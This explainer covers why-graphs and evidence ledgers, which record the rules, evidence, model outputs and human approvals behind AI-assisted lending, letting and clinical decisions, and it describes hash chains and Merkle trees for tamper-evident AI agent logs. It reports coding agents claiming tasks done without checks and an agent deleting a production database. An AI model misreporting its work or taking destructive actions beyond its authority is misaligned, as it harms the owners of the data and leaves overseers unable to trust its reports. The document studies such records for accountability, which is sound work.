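# Why-graphs and evidence ledgers: recording which rule, evidence and model output led to an AI-assisted decision

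## What a why-graph and an evidence ledger record

A why-graph records one decision as a graph. It links the decision to the rule behind it, the evidence, the output of any AI model involved, the people who approved it, and the action that followed. An evidence ledger stores such records and is structured so that later changes can be detected. Engineers have proposed both for software that helps make decisions in fields such as lending, auditing and health care, and more recently for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Why-graphs and evidence ledgers draw on the older idea of provenance, which is information about where a thing came from and what produced it.

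Suppose a letting agency turns down an applicant for a flat, and the applicant asks why. Software fetched a credit report and a reference from the last landlord, used a trained model to estimate the risk of missed rent, compared the estimate with a threshold in the agency's policy, and sent the case to an employee, who clicked "confirm". Each component wrote a timestamped line to a log.

The agency can use that log to tell the applicant that the refusal went out at 14:07, that the model ran four seconds after the credit report arrived, and which employee had the case open. But if the agency changed its threshold that week, the log may not show which version applied. It shows that the landlord's reference arrived before the model ran, but not that the model received it. It also doesn't show whether the employee considered the case before clicking or clicked without considering it, perhaps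 as one of two hundred that morning.

Often the lines are in separate logs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes four layers with no shared record. Machine-learning frameworks log the model run, policy engines log how rules were evaluated, and monitoring platforms log system health and data movement. Governance frameworks list what an organisation should record but give no format. Solozobov identified more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered all four layers. The survey is also used to argue for Solozobov's own format, so its criteria favour that format, but the records are still fragmented.

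Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared an ordinary log with a fuller record, called a "decision artifact", by writing six questions for an auditor and trying to answer them from each. The records covered ten decisions about whether software could run on a computing cluster. The ordinary log was enough to answer two questions, which were whether the system admitted the request and the reasons for any rejection. The decision artifact was enough to answer all six, including what else the system considered and whether an auditor could re-derive the choice from the record alone. The comparison is rough because ten decisions is a small sample and the software behind the ordinary log processed only one proposal at a time, so it had no alternatives to record. The score of six out of six is also generous, since the prototype's records contained no information about context and gave the policy version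 only in the text of a violation message.

### Nodes and edges

A graph in this sense consists of items (nodes) and directed links between them (edges). A why-graph has six kinds of node.

| Node | What it holds | In the letting case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, with its version | The policy in force at the time of the decision | Tenant policy, version 12: refuse above a risk of 0.30 |
| Evidence | The material that went into the decision | The credit report |
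| Model output | What the model returned, with the model's version | A risk estimate of 0.41 |
| Human approval | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they chose | The employee's confirmation |
| Action | What the system then set out to do | Sending the refusal |
| Result | What in fact happened | The refusal reached the applicant |

The edges show what led to the decision more reliably than timestamps do. A reviewer can follow them back from the refusal to the employee's confirmation, then to version 12 of the policy and the estimate of 0.41, and from the estimate to the model and the credit report. If the software records every input and no edge runs from the landlord's reference to the model, the agency can tell the applicant that the reference was not used in the estimate.

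The record needs to include the rule's version because the policy may change before anyone reviews the decision. *Towards ProofWeave* (2026), a design for overseeing AI agents, binds what the agent was attempting, what the control decided, and a snapshot of the policy in force at the time into one signed record. Without the snapshot, a reviewer a year later could easily mistake the current policy for the one that applied.

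Another reason to give action and result separate nodes is that a requested action can fail, and an agent can report finishing work that nobody has checked. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied the logs of 45 working sessions with AI coding agents. Of the 3,548 file edits that the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, so a record that treated each request as a result would include 40 edits that never happened. The agents also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, and for 186 of those (57.8%) Khan and K S found no test or other check between the edit and the claim. All the sessions come from one developer's workstation, and the 57.8% figure depends on a rule-based classifier that Khan personally audited, so the rate may well differ elsewhere. Even so, a graph should record an agent's report that it finished separately from whether it did.

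"Why-graph" is a descriptive label that no standard defines. The closest established term is "provenance graph". Solozobov uses "decision trace", Khan and K S use "evidence graph", and Chernov's decision artifact centres on the choice among alternatives. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) attaches provenance to a formal argument so that an auditor can find which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted it and which reviewer approved it.

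The closest thing to a common vocabulary is *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the credit report or the risk estimate. An activity takes place over time and acts on or with entities, such as running the model or reviewing the case. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is not limited to AI agents.

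Relations between these types have names in the past tense because they describe what has already happened. For example, running the model *used* the credit report, the risk estimate *wasGeneratedBy* running the model, and the review *wasAssociatedWith* the employee. The graph can record a rule as a "plan", PROV's term for the steps an agent intended to follow. Because plans change over time, PROV treats them as entities with their own provenance.

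In PROV, use followed by generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the thing used must also have influenced the thing generated. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that colour and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the colour. PROV leaves open how to establish influence. So if the letting agency's model received the landlord's reference, the graph can correctly record both the reference and the 0.41 without settling whether the reference affected the number.

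### Why the ledger is a separate thing

An evidence ledger is append-only, meaning that new records are added at the end and old ones are left unchanged. It uses hashes to make changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Anyone who has the old fingerprint can compute a new one from the data and compare the two. Most ledgers also store each record's hash in the next record, which links every record to the one before it.

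Neither the graph nor the ledger is much use to the refused applicant alone. The graph links the refusal to its grounds, but without a ledger the agency could redraw those links before a hearing. The ledger preserves the records but doesn't show how they led to the refusal. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) makes the same distinction between provenance, the ability to reconstruct what led to a conclusion, and integrity, the ability to show that the reconstruction rests on unchanged records.

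The graph and the ledger can share a single file, as in Nakrani's software, where each event lists the earlier events it depends on and carries the hash of its predecessor. Khan and K S keep two layers, a ledger that holds events and a graph that a program builds from them. They separate the two because some edges are interpretation. Software captures a recorded edge when the event happens, while a person or program adds an inferred edge later. In Soei's design, every inferred edge carries a confidence score, the version of the inference method and the identifiers of the events that support it. If the method turns out to be poor, its users can discard the inferred edges and build new ones from the same ledger. If they had written the inferred edges into the ledger as plain events, those guesses would have had the same protection as the facts and been indistinguishable from them.

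A ledger also doesn't have to contain the evidence. Nakrani's events can hold a source document's hash instead of its contents, which is enough to prove later exactly which version informed a decision. One reason to leave the contents out is that they may include secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 raw log records from 16 of the 45 sessions. But if the ledger holds only the hash, somebody has to keep the original, because an applicant can't learn from the hash what was in a credit report that the agency has since deleted.

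### Where the idea comes from

Programs have been able to explain their conclusions for about fifty years. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by applying rules that its builders had acquired from medical experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in program code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. By 1975 the commands WHY and HOW had replaced RULE.

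*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists three facts already established about it, and displays the rule that needs the answer. A second WHY moves up a step, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The physician can also use HOW to trace a fact back to its source. For one of the three facts, the program cites the physician's own answer to question 11.

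These commands drew on a "history tree", which had a node for each goal and recorded which rules the program had tried, whether they succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. The tree was effectively a why-graph. MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying the rules, so displaying a rule gave the actual grounds for a conclusion, an advantage that later systems lost. However, the developers came to see that the rules did not contain the medical knowledge that justified them, so a student could learn that a rule applied without learning why it was sensible.

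Database researchers have studied similar questions about query results. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced a result's presence, from where-provenance, the location a value came from. If a query lists the salaries of staff in Leeds, the where-provenance of a figure is one cell in the salary table, while its why-provenance also includes the entry that places the employee in Leeds. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) adds how-provenance, which describes how the inputs combined.

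The nearest literal forerunner of the why-graph is probably the graph that *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) builds for database queries. Its example uses a table of train connections and a rule that finds pairs of cities with a one-change journey but no direct train. To explain why Seattle is reachable from New York in this way, the system draws a graph with two successful uses of the rule, one through Washington and one through Chicago, and connects each to the table entries (or missing entries) that satisfy its conditions. It can also explain why a result is missing. New York is not reachable from Seattle, and the graph explaining this shows four failed uses of the rule, one for each city in the table as the possible stop, with the missing connections that made each fail.

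A refused applicant usually asks this second sort of question, wanting to know why they did *not* get the flat. MYCIN handled such questions similarly, by reporting what had blocked the rules that would have led to the other conclusion. Both systems could do this because explicit conditions determined the outcome, and these can be checked to find which ones failed. The letting agency can do the same for its threshold but not for the 0.41, since a trained model does not normally come with a readable list of conditions.

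Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, extended the idea beyond a single program or database. They define decision provenance as using provenance methods to expose a "decision pipeline", meaning the inputs to a decision, its nature, and its later effects across every system and organisation involved. They argue that much of the difficulty in holding anyone responsible comes from the connections between systems. A faulty sensor can cause trouble several systems away, just as one wrong entry at a credit bureau can feed the letting agency's model and then those of other landlords. They aim to find the component or organisation that deserves a closer look first, and inspect the model itself later. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, widen this to "reviewability", which also includes records of how people designed, tested and deployed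 a system.

### Four questions to ask of a record

Anyone relying on such a record can ask whether it is unaltered, whether it is complete, whether it links the decision to its grounds, and whether it explains the model's output. Someone who confirms one of these still knows very little about the others.

Hashes help detect only those changes made after an entry is recorded. Nakrani explicitly assumes that the software capturing events records them accurately. If the software writes a false entry, the ledger will preserve it and every check will pass.

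How complete the records are depends on how they were made. Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed provenance, which an application writes because its programmers included code to do so, from observed provenance, which the operating system or platform captures from outside. Disclosed provenance leaves out whatever the programmers did not think of. Observed provenance captures more, but the records are very large and complicated, and both kinds still miss some things. For example, if the employee telephoned the old landlord before clicking "confirm", there may be no software record of the call.

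A store can hold every event, unaltered, without linking the decision to its grounds. A refused applicant would then receive true statements with no indication of which ones mattered to the refusal. The store has to include those links, which are the graph's edges, and a reader has to be able to tell the recorded edges from the inferred ones.

The model's output is the hardest of the four. Solozobov holds that a good decision record allows full reconstruction of the causes when a system runs on rules, or on rules and models together. For a pure machine-learning system, the record captures the inputs, the confidence and the authorisation around the output, but not the model's internal reasoning. An agency could ask a language model to write out its reasons, but those reasons are another output, and the agency would need separate evidence of their faithfulness, meaning how well they match what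 caused the answer. So the letting agency can prove to the applicant that 0.41 was above the limit of 0.30 under version 12 of its policy, but its graph and ledger may give no explanation of why the model returned 0.41 and not 0.25.

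## A loan decision recorded as a graph

Loan decisions suit a why-graph because they often combine fixed rules, a model's prediction and a person's judgement. Computer scientists at King's College London and legal experts at the University of Southampton built a detailed example in a three-month project with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes how they recorded each step of an automated loan process and used the record to answer applicants' questions.

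The team invented a lender whose software predicts the probability of "charge-off", meaning that the borrower is unlikely to repay. The software rejects an application if the probability is above 50%, approves it if the probability is 20% or less, and otherwise sends it to a loan officer. The applications and the officer are fictitious, and the software simulates the officer's decisions.

In two workshops with ICO experts, the team listed questions that people might ask in light of data protection and equality law, grouped them by concern, and wrote sample answers by hand. They then worked out which facts a record would need to support each answer.

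This produced thirteen categories of explanation. Eight cover an applicant's concerns, such as whether a person took part in the decision, which data the lender used or ignored, and where the data came from. The other five cover the lender's concerns, including who selected the data, how the lender chose its thresholds, and how often anyone rechecks the model's accuracy. The prototype supports eight of the thirteen. The team left out three categories on fairness and bias because there is no consensus on how to define them, and two on governance and monitoring because the answers depend on human processes outside the loan software.

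### Application 48

The team added code to the loan software so that every step produced PROV records, using the entities, activities and agents described earlier. The published example is application 48, in which a plant operator in Arizona with an annual income of 90,000 asks to borrow 35,000 over 60 months to consolidate debts. The graph links the application to the applicant, a credit history to the agency that provided it, and a credit score to the US scoring company FICO.

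The software combined these three inputs into a list of features, the values a model takes in. A classification activity used the features to generate a recommendation with a charge-off probability of 0.354. A review activity then used the recommendation and the three original inputs to generate the final decision. The graph links the review to officer 112 and to the lender's 2019 review policy, which it records as a PROV plan.

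The recommendation was "approved", but the officer rejected the application. The graph shows who overruled the software, what information the officer used and which policy applied. It doesn't include a reason for the rejection, which is understandable in a simulation, but a real lender would need to add one. The printed graph also has no node for the 20% limit that sent the case to an officer, so a reader would have to look that up elsewhere.

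### Turning the graph into sentences

A full record has too much detail for an applicant, so the team wrote a template for each category of explanation. Each template has a query that extracts the relevant part of the graph, and text with gaps for the results. The open-source library SimpleNLG then produces grammatical sentences.

For example, one template covers whether the lender reached its decision solely by automated means. Its query relies on labels that the team attached to the nodes, including one that marks an activity as human-led. If a credit officer reviewed the case, the answer is "No", followed by text that identifies the officer and lists the application, recommendation, credit reference and credit score that the officer used. If the programmers forget to add the labels, the software can't produce the explanation.

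A label of this kind can't show how much the human contributed. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to determine whether a person's involvement was meaningful, or which labels would help. They also say their answers about excluded data cover only "syntactic usage". The graph can show that the software never passed an applicant's job title to the model, but it can't show whether data the model did receive affected the result, as with the landlord's reference earlier. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions accordingly cites the method as an example of how to explain the handling of data before it reaches the black-box model.

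The work continued as PLEAD, a project with a £600,000 grant and partners including the credit agency Experian and Southampton City Council (Krause, 2022, *Cracking the black box*). The project's demonstration website, King's College London's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, has scenarios for loans, credit cards and school places.

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) describe the later version in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* and state that provenance itself is not an explanation. Their example query starts at a credit decision, follows derivation links back through any number of steps, and collects every credit record it reaches. The records complete a sentence that begins "Your credit score was impacted by", perhaps with the applicant's salary and a late payment.

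The word "impacted" is stronger than the query justifies. The query finds records with a chain of links to the decision, but it doesn't test whether a different salary would have changed the score, or in which direction. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about a credit-limit recommendation, where a provenance trace establishes lineage but not materiality (whether a piece of evidence made a difference). The PLEAD engineers chose templates over generative AI because legal explanations must be precise and not misleading. Templates prevent invented facts, but a template can still contain a misleading verb.

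### How the team evaluated it

The 2020 project tested whether the explanations were technically feasible, and left for later work whether applicants would understand or accept them. The 2022 paper mostly measured engineering effort. Engineers needed about 2 hours for each of the 12 sentences in the school scenario, and about 6.5 hours for each of the 34 in the credit card scenario, where they were still building some of the tools. These estimates are based on the dates of file changes and exclude the work of connecting the system to a live application. The engineers were also among the paper's authors.

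The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, in some cases because the graph lacked something that a sentence needed. This supports writing the answers first, since a lender that finds such a gap after refusing someone can't always recover the missing fact. Real systems may have larger gaps. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's paper on AI agents in regulated finance, reports that no agent framework in one production deployment natively produced a record good enough for stating the reasons for a refusal.

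Huynh and colleagues report in a footnote that eight people from a credit agency and four from a school admissions team were overwhelmingly positive about the explanations. PLEAD's own summary also describes staff who saw the explanations as a potential way to improve transparency. But these people work for the organisations that make or support the decisions, so their approval is weak evidence that a refused applicant could use the explanations to notice a mistake.

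### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An applicant earns 2,400 a month and asks for a loan with a monthly repayment of 900. The lender's policy caps the repayment at 35% of income, and this one comes to 37.5%. A model gives the application a score of 0.62, below the policy's minimum of 0.70. A loan officer confirms the refusal.

The graph has nine nodes and nine edges. Each edge runs from a node to something that it came from.

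| Node | Content | Edges back to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (action) | Decline the loan | Confirmation |
| Confirmation (human approval) | The officer confirmed the refusal | Cap check, score check |
| Cap check (evidence) | 37.5% is above 35%: fail | Application, cap rule |
| Cap rule (rule) | Policy version 3: repayment at most 35% of income | None |
| Score check (evidence) | 0.62 is below 0.70: fail | Model score, score rule |
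| Score rule (rule) | Policy version 3: score at least 0.70 | None |
| Model score (model output) | 0.62, from model version 7 | Application, credit file |
| Application (evidence) | Income 2,400, repayment 900 | None |
| Credit file (evidence) | The applicant's credit history | None |

A reader who traces the graph backward from the refusal first reaches the officer's confirmation, where the path splits. One branch leads to the cap check, and from there to the application and the cap rule. The reader can divide 900 by 2,400 to get 0.375, which is above the 0.35 cap and fully explains the check's result.

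The applicant can also dispute the decision. The income may be wrong, or version 3 of the policy may not yet have been in force, and the same application would have met version 2's cap of 40%. The rule node should therefore also give the date its version took effect. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. The paper also distinguishes explaining how a decision arose from justifying it as acceptable. The cap node explains why 37.5% failed, but the lender would have to justify separately why 35% is a reasonable limit.

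The other branch begins just as clearly, since 0.62 is below 0.70. One step further back is the node for the model score, which records the model version and links to the application and the credit file. As in the letting case, the path ends there without a reason for the number. If the model had returned 0.72, the node would have had the same version and inputs, and the graph would have looked just as complete.

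### What a counterfactual needs

A refused applicant may well ask a counterfactual question, which is about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, would the lender still have refused if the application had failed only the cap check? The nine nodes don't contain the answer, because both checks failed and the graph doesn't record how the lender combines them, so at least two policies are consistent with the record.

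| Situation | Policy A: refuse if either check fails | Policy B: refuse only if both checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail, as recorded | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only the cap check fails | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the score check fails | Refuse | Approve |

The cap alone would have been enough to cause the refusal under policy A, but not under policy B. The lender therefore needs to record the combining rule as a tenth node, with its own version, and link the decision to it.

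Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, explains that a provenance graph can serve as a causal model if the reader knows how to interpret each processing step as a function, a procedure that gives a definite output for any input. The reader can then "intervene" by fixing one value and recalculating everything that depends on it.

Cheney also grades graphs by what they can predict. A pointwise approximation reproduces the values from one run, so a list of results is enough. A local approximation also predicts how that run would have changed if someone had set an intermediate value differently, so it has to include the relations between values. A global approximation predicts the result for any inputs.

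In the loan example, "cap check failed, score check failed, loan refused" records what happened but doesn't show how a different input would have changed the decision. Once the lender adds the rule for combining the two checks, the graph can show what would have happened if the model score had been 0.75. The score check would have passed and the cap check would still have failed, so the lender would have refused the loan under policy A but approved it under policy B. This assumes that the officer would have followed the policy, which no graph can guarantee.

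A question about a different application is harder to answer. The cap allows a monthly repayment of 840, so reducing the requested repayment by 60 would pass the cap check. But the repayment is also an input to the model, so the score might change too, and calculating the new score would require running model version 7 on the altered application. Similarly, when an applicant asks whether home ownership biased the decision, the King's demonstrator runs the loan software again with a different value in that field.

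*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) combines provenance with DiCE, a tool that searches for changes to a model's inputs that would change its output. To support this, the record has to include which features the developers selected for the model. The applicant might learn from such a search that a repayment of 780 would have passed both checks. This is useful advice, but it doesn't explain the model's calculation.

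Following the edges also tends to produce too many causes. Cheney calls the result a safe over-approximation because it includes everything that could have contributed, even items that made no difference in the particular case. The credit file in the loan graph may be one such item.

Identifying the actual causes is difficult even when every rule is explicit. Under policy A, the applicant failed both the cap check and the score check, and either failure alone would have led to refusal. Testing whether the refusal would have happened without a given failure would therefore identify neither failure as a cause. Cheney uses a definition from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that avoids this result by allowing other values to change during the test. If the score is set to a passing value, the cap check decides the outcome, so the cap failure counts as a cause. In large graphs this test can require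 an impractical amount of computation, and a query that only follows links can't replace it.

### A clinical system with explicit rules

A system can answer more of these questions if explicit rules produce its recommendations. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes such a system for suspected dengue, malaria and influenza. An earlier program compares a patient's findings with medical knowledge about each disease and calculates scores. The new system takes those scores unchanged and applies fixed rules to decide what to recommend.

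Each time the software applies a rule, it records the premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion and a reason. For example, a rule for confirmatory tests recommends a blood test called NS1 if evidence that matters for dengue is missing and the policy catalogue lists NS1 for that evidence. The software records both conditions as premises. It can't recommend a test that isn't in the catalogue.

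This requires an exact definition of "missing", so the system separately records whether anyone measured each finding, how completely the software represents it, and how closely it matches the disease. Patient 152, for example, had a white-cell finding that did not match the dengue pattern at all, but the system still records it as observed. The patient's NS1 result was missing, so only that result could help trigger a recommendation to test.

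Das and colleagues checked 33,867 records, covering three diseases for each of 11,289 patients. The labels for availability and completeness agreed in 99.29% of 1.7 million rows. All 12,117 disagreements came from five recurring terminology conflicts between the exported tables. They also inserted 450 faults, including false patient facts, unknown rule identifiers and tests outside the catalogue, one at a time into copies of 90 records. Their checking program detected all 450 faults and accepted the 90 unaltered records.

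In a more revealing experiment, they broadened the definition of "missing" to include findings that were only partly represented or did not match the disease. This changed the recommended actions in 20 of the 90 records, adding 30 actions and removing 10. All 10 removed actions were recommendations for urgent review. In those cases, the software had partly represented a finding of haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can be a warning sign in dengue. Relabelling the finding as unobserved switched off the rule for urgent review and switched on another that recommended fluids and rest.

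Applying the rules again to both versions of the data reproduced all 40 changes and showed which condition caused each one. The loan graph could support the same analysis for the cap but not for the model score.

The clinical records also have gaps. One rule tests whether a finding matches the disease, but the saved record omits that test from its premises, and some steps keep at most eight findings. The system also inherits its disease scores and labels for observed findings, so an incorrect label could suppress a test that the patient needs. Das and colleagues evaluated whether the records were consistent with the rules and data, but did not test whether the recommendations helped patients. Two clinical co-authors reviewed the recommendation policy. The system has no cryptographic protection against tampering, so its records would still need an evidence ledger.

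### Does structure make a decision explainable?

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a test that treats a model as a graph. To pass, a model needs an explanation of each part, and of how the parts combine, that someone can state and support. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no conditions, pass because every path lists its conditions and exactly one path applies to any case. The cap check would pass for the same reason. The model score would fail if its single node in the loan graph were the only account available, because that node contains no explanation to test.

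A readable path may still be a poor explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn whether one number is larger than another. The tree can break this simple idea into many if-then rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. A lender could likewise give an applicant a hundred correct conditions without explaining the principle behind them.

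Seeing even a short, exact rule can make people worse at spotting mistakes. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an experiment in which 8,860 adults judged five hypothetical credit decisions, including three wrongful refusals. Two groups saw the same explanation, but one also saw the exact decision rule. When the algorithm had relied too heavily on one fact, 59% of people who saw the rule challenged the refusal, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The gap was smaller when the algorithm had ignored relevant information (31% compared with 36%) or used incorrect data (93% compared with 95%).

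The people who judged most accurately overall had seen only the data available to the algorithm, with no explanation of its logic, but they were the least confident in their ability to challenge a decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is sensible. The experiment wasn't designed to test that mechanism, and it used a simplified credit algorithm that the researchers built themselves. The result is still a reason for caution about the cap node, because an applicant who can verify that 37.5% is above 35% may be less inclined to question the 35% cap.

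For the model step, a lender can add information about how the inputs affected the score. *CredWise* (2026), a design for assessing credit risk, uses a method called SHAP, which divides a model's output into a base value and a contribution from each feature:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the output for one applicant, φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is one feature's contribution. In the loan example, the base value might be 0.74, with −0.09 for the repayment, −0.05 for income and +0.02 for the credit history, for a total of 0.62. The lender could attach these figures to the score node to show the applicant that the repayment lowered the score more than income did.

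The applicant couldn't add back 0.09 to find the score for a smaller loan, because the contributions describe this application and may all change for another. CredWise also treats them as evidence about the model, not as causal claims about how borrowers behave. So the figures would show how much the repayment lowered the score, but not why model version 7 gives a repayment of 900 that much weight, or whether it should.

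## A tamper-evident recorder for AI agents

A lender that stores its own why-graph could alter it before a dispute, and the operator of an AI agent could alter the agent's much longer record. An agent may take thousands of actions over several hours, and the harm often comes from the sequence rather than any one action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the live database a business runs on, as Replit's agent did in 2025. Investigators would want to know which command ran, what safety check evaluated it and whether anyone approved it. The operator may be at fault, so Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a recorder whose output an outsider can check without trusting the operator.

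### What the recorder stores

Each time the agent uses a tool, such as a command line or a database, the recorder intercepts the call and writes an event with eight fields. In the invented example below, an agent is supposed to clear out test data but deletes a table of customer orders.

| Field | What it holds | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Delete the table "orders" |
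| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Destructive-command check, version 4: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, what prompt they saw and when | An engineer approved "Delete test table?" at 09:12 |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | The delete command, with the address of the production database |
| Effects | The response, change or error that followed | 48,000 rows deleted |
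| Context provenance | Hashes of retrieved documents, earlier tool outputs, and the environment | A setup guide; environment: production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tool wrappers and add-ons | The hash of agent version 2.3 |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, a link to its request, and the authority it gave | A planning agent, for test data only |

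The first six fields correspond to the six kinds of node in a why-graph. The other two matter for agents because their software changes often and because one agent can assign work to another. From this event, an investigator could tell that the engineer approved deleting a test table but the command went to the production database. The investigator would then need to find out how the production address got into the command. It may have come from the setup guide.

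The recorder logs what the model proposed but leaves out its reasoning, meaning the text that many models produce before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that this text varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard, does include reasoning traces, alongside messages and tool calls. This gives investigators more to read, but protecting the traces from alteration doesn't show that they reflect what caused the action.

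A full event may be confidential, so the operator can have the recorder encrypt it. The recorder stores each event separately from a short record that holds the event's number, its hash, the tool's name and the time. The protective layers apply directly to the short records and, through the hashes, to the events. This works only if the same event always turns into the same bytes. Two programs can write the same data as JSON, a common text format, with the fields in a different order, which would produce different hashes. The recorder avoids this by using a strict version of another format, CBOR.

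### The hash chain

The simplest protection is a hash chain. Nakrani's AuditWeave, the evidence ledger described earlier, uses only this layer. It computes each event's hash from the event's content, its position and the previous event's hash, which can be written as:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the event at position i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining data end to end. The Flight Recorder uses a slightly different chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the whole previous entry.

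Suppose such a chain contains four events from the deletion case, and the operator later changes the second so that the check appears to have allowed the deletion without asking anyone. The hashes in this table are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Position | Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model proposes the deletion | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The check escalates (changed to "allows") | a940 | 3bd2 |
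| 3 | The engineer approves | 52f8 | e617 |
| 4 | The deletion runs | d08b | 91ca |

A verifier recomputes each hash from the start. The first matches, but for the second the verifier gets 3bd2 where the file contains a940, which reveals the change. If the operator replaces a940 with 3bd2 to hide it, event 3 fails the check because its original hash was based on a940, and correcting event 3 makes event 4 fail. The operator therefore has to replace every hash from the change to the end of the file. The file then passes, and only someone who kept a copy of d08b elsewhere can detect the change.

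To test AuditWeave, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 500 trials each. Verification detected all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani points out, this follows from how hash chains work, so the trials mainly confirm that the code does what it should. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave can't detect an owner who changes an event and then recomputes the chain, which is possible because the hash formula contains no secret. AuditWeave took about 39 microseconds per event to record 100,000 events, so an owner could presumably rebuild a chain of that length in about four seconds.

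The newest events are also a weak point. If someone deletes the last event, every hash in the shortened chain is still correct. A verifier would notice the deletion only if they knew how many events to expect or had a copy of the missing hash.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the same kind of chain to record how an organisation selects, trains, approves and deploys a model. In one scenario, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product to a customer. The trail would show which version was live at the time, which prompt templates and settings it used, who authorised its release, and any exceptions they granted. Staff enter approvals and waivers through a small command-line program, which writes them to the same file as the events from the training software.

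Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but that claim is too strong for the newest entries, for the reason just given. They are more cautious about causes. The trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

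### Merkle trees

A plain chain is inconvenient for proving a single event to an outsider, because the outsider may need every record between that event and a hash they trust. The Flight Recorder therefore groups events into batches called epochs, usually of 100 events in the tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each. With four short records, r₁ to r₄, the tree has three levels:

L₁ = H(r₁), L₂ = H(r₂), L₃ = H(r₃), L₄ = H(r₄)

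A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

M = H(A ‖ B)

The four L values are the leaves, and M is the Merkle root. Suppose an auditor already has M and wants to check event 3. The operator supplies r₃ and two hashes, L₄ and A. The auditor computes L₃ from r₃, then B from L₃ and L₄, then M from A and B. If the result equals the auditor's original M, event 3 was in the epoch in exactly this form. If the operator had altered r₃, then L₃, B and M would all differ. The auditor doesn't need the records of the other three events.

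These proofs stay short because each additional hash doubles the number of events the tree can hold. An epoch of 100 events needs 7 hashes, and 10,000 events need 14. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a similar log for agents that run on people's own computers. The log's proofs measured 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

The Flight Recorder also lets the operator disclose events selectively. It derives a key for each epoch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch's key. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't derive any other keys from them. However, if a court orders the operator to hand over an epoch's key, whoever receives it can decrypt every event in that epoch.

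### Epoch roots and anchoring

The recorder links the epochs together as well. It combines each Merkle root with the result for the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, and Rₜ is its epoch root. The first epoch has no previous root, so it uses 32 zero bytes instead. If someone removes epoch 5 and its root, R₆ no longer matches the value computed from the remaining roots, so a verifier can detect the gap.

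The operator still controls all of these values. Someone with full access to the machine can recompute the chain, the trees and the epoch roots, just as an AuditWeave owner can recompute a chain. Zhang's log has the same weakness, since someone with administrator rights can stop the software and reconstruct the tree.

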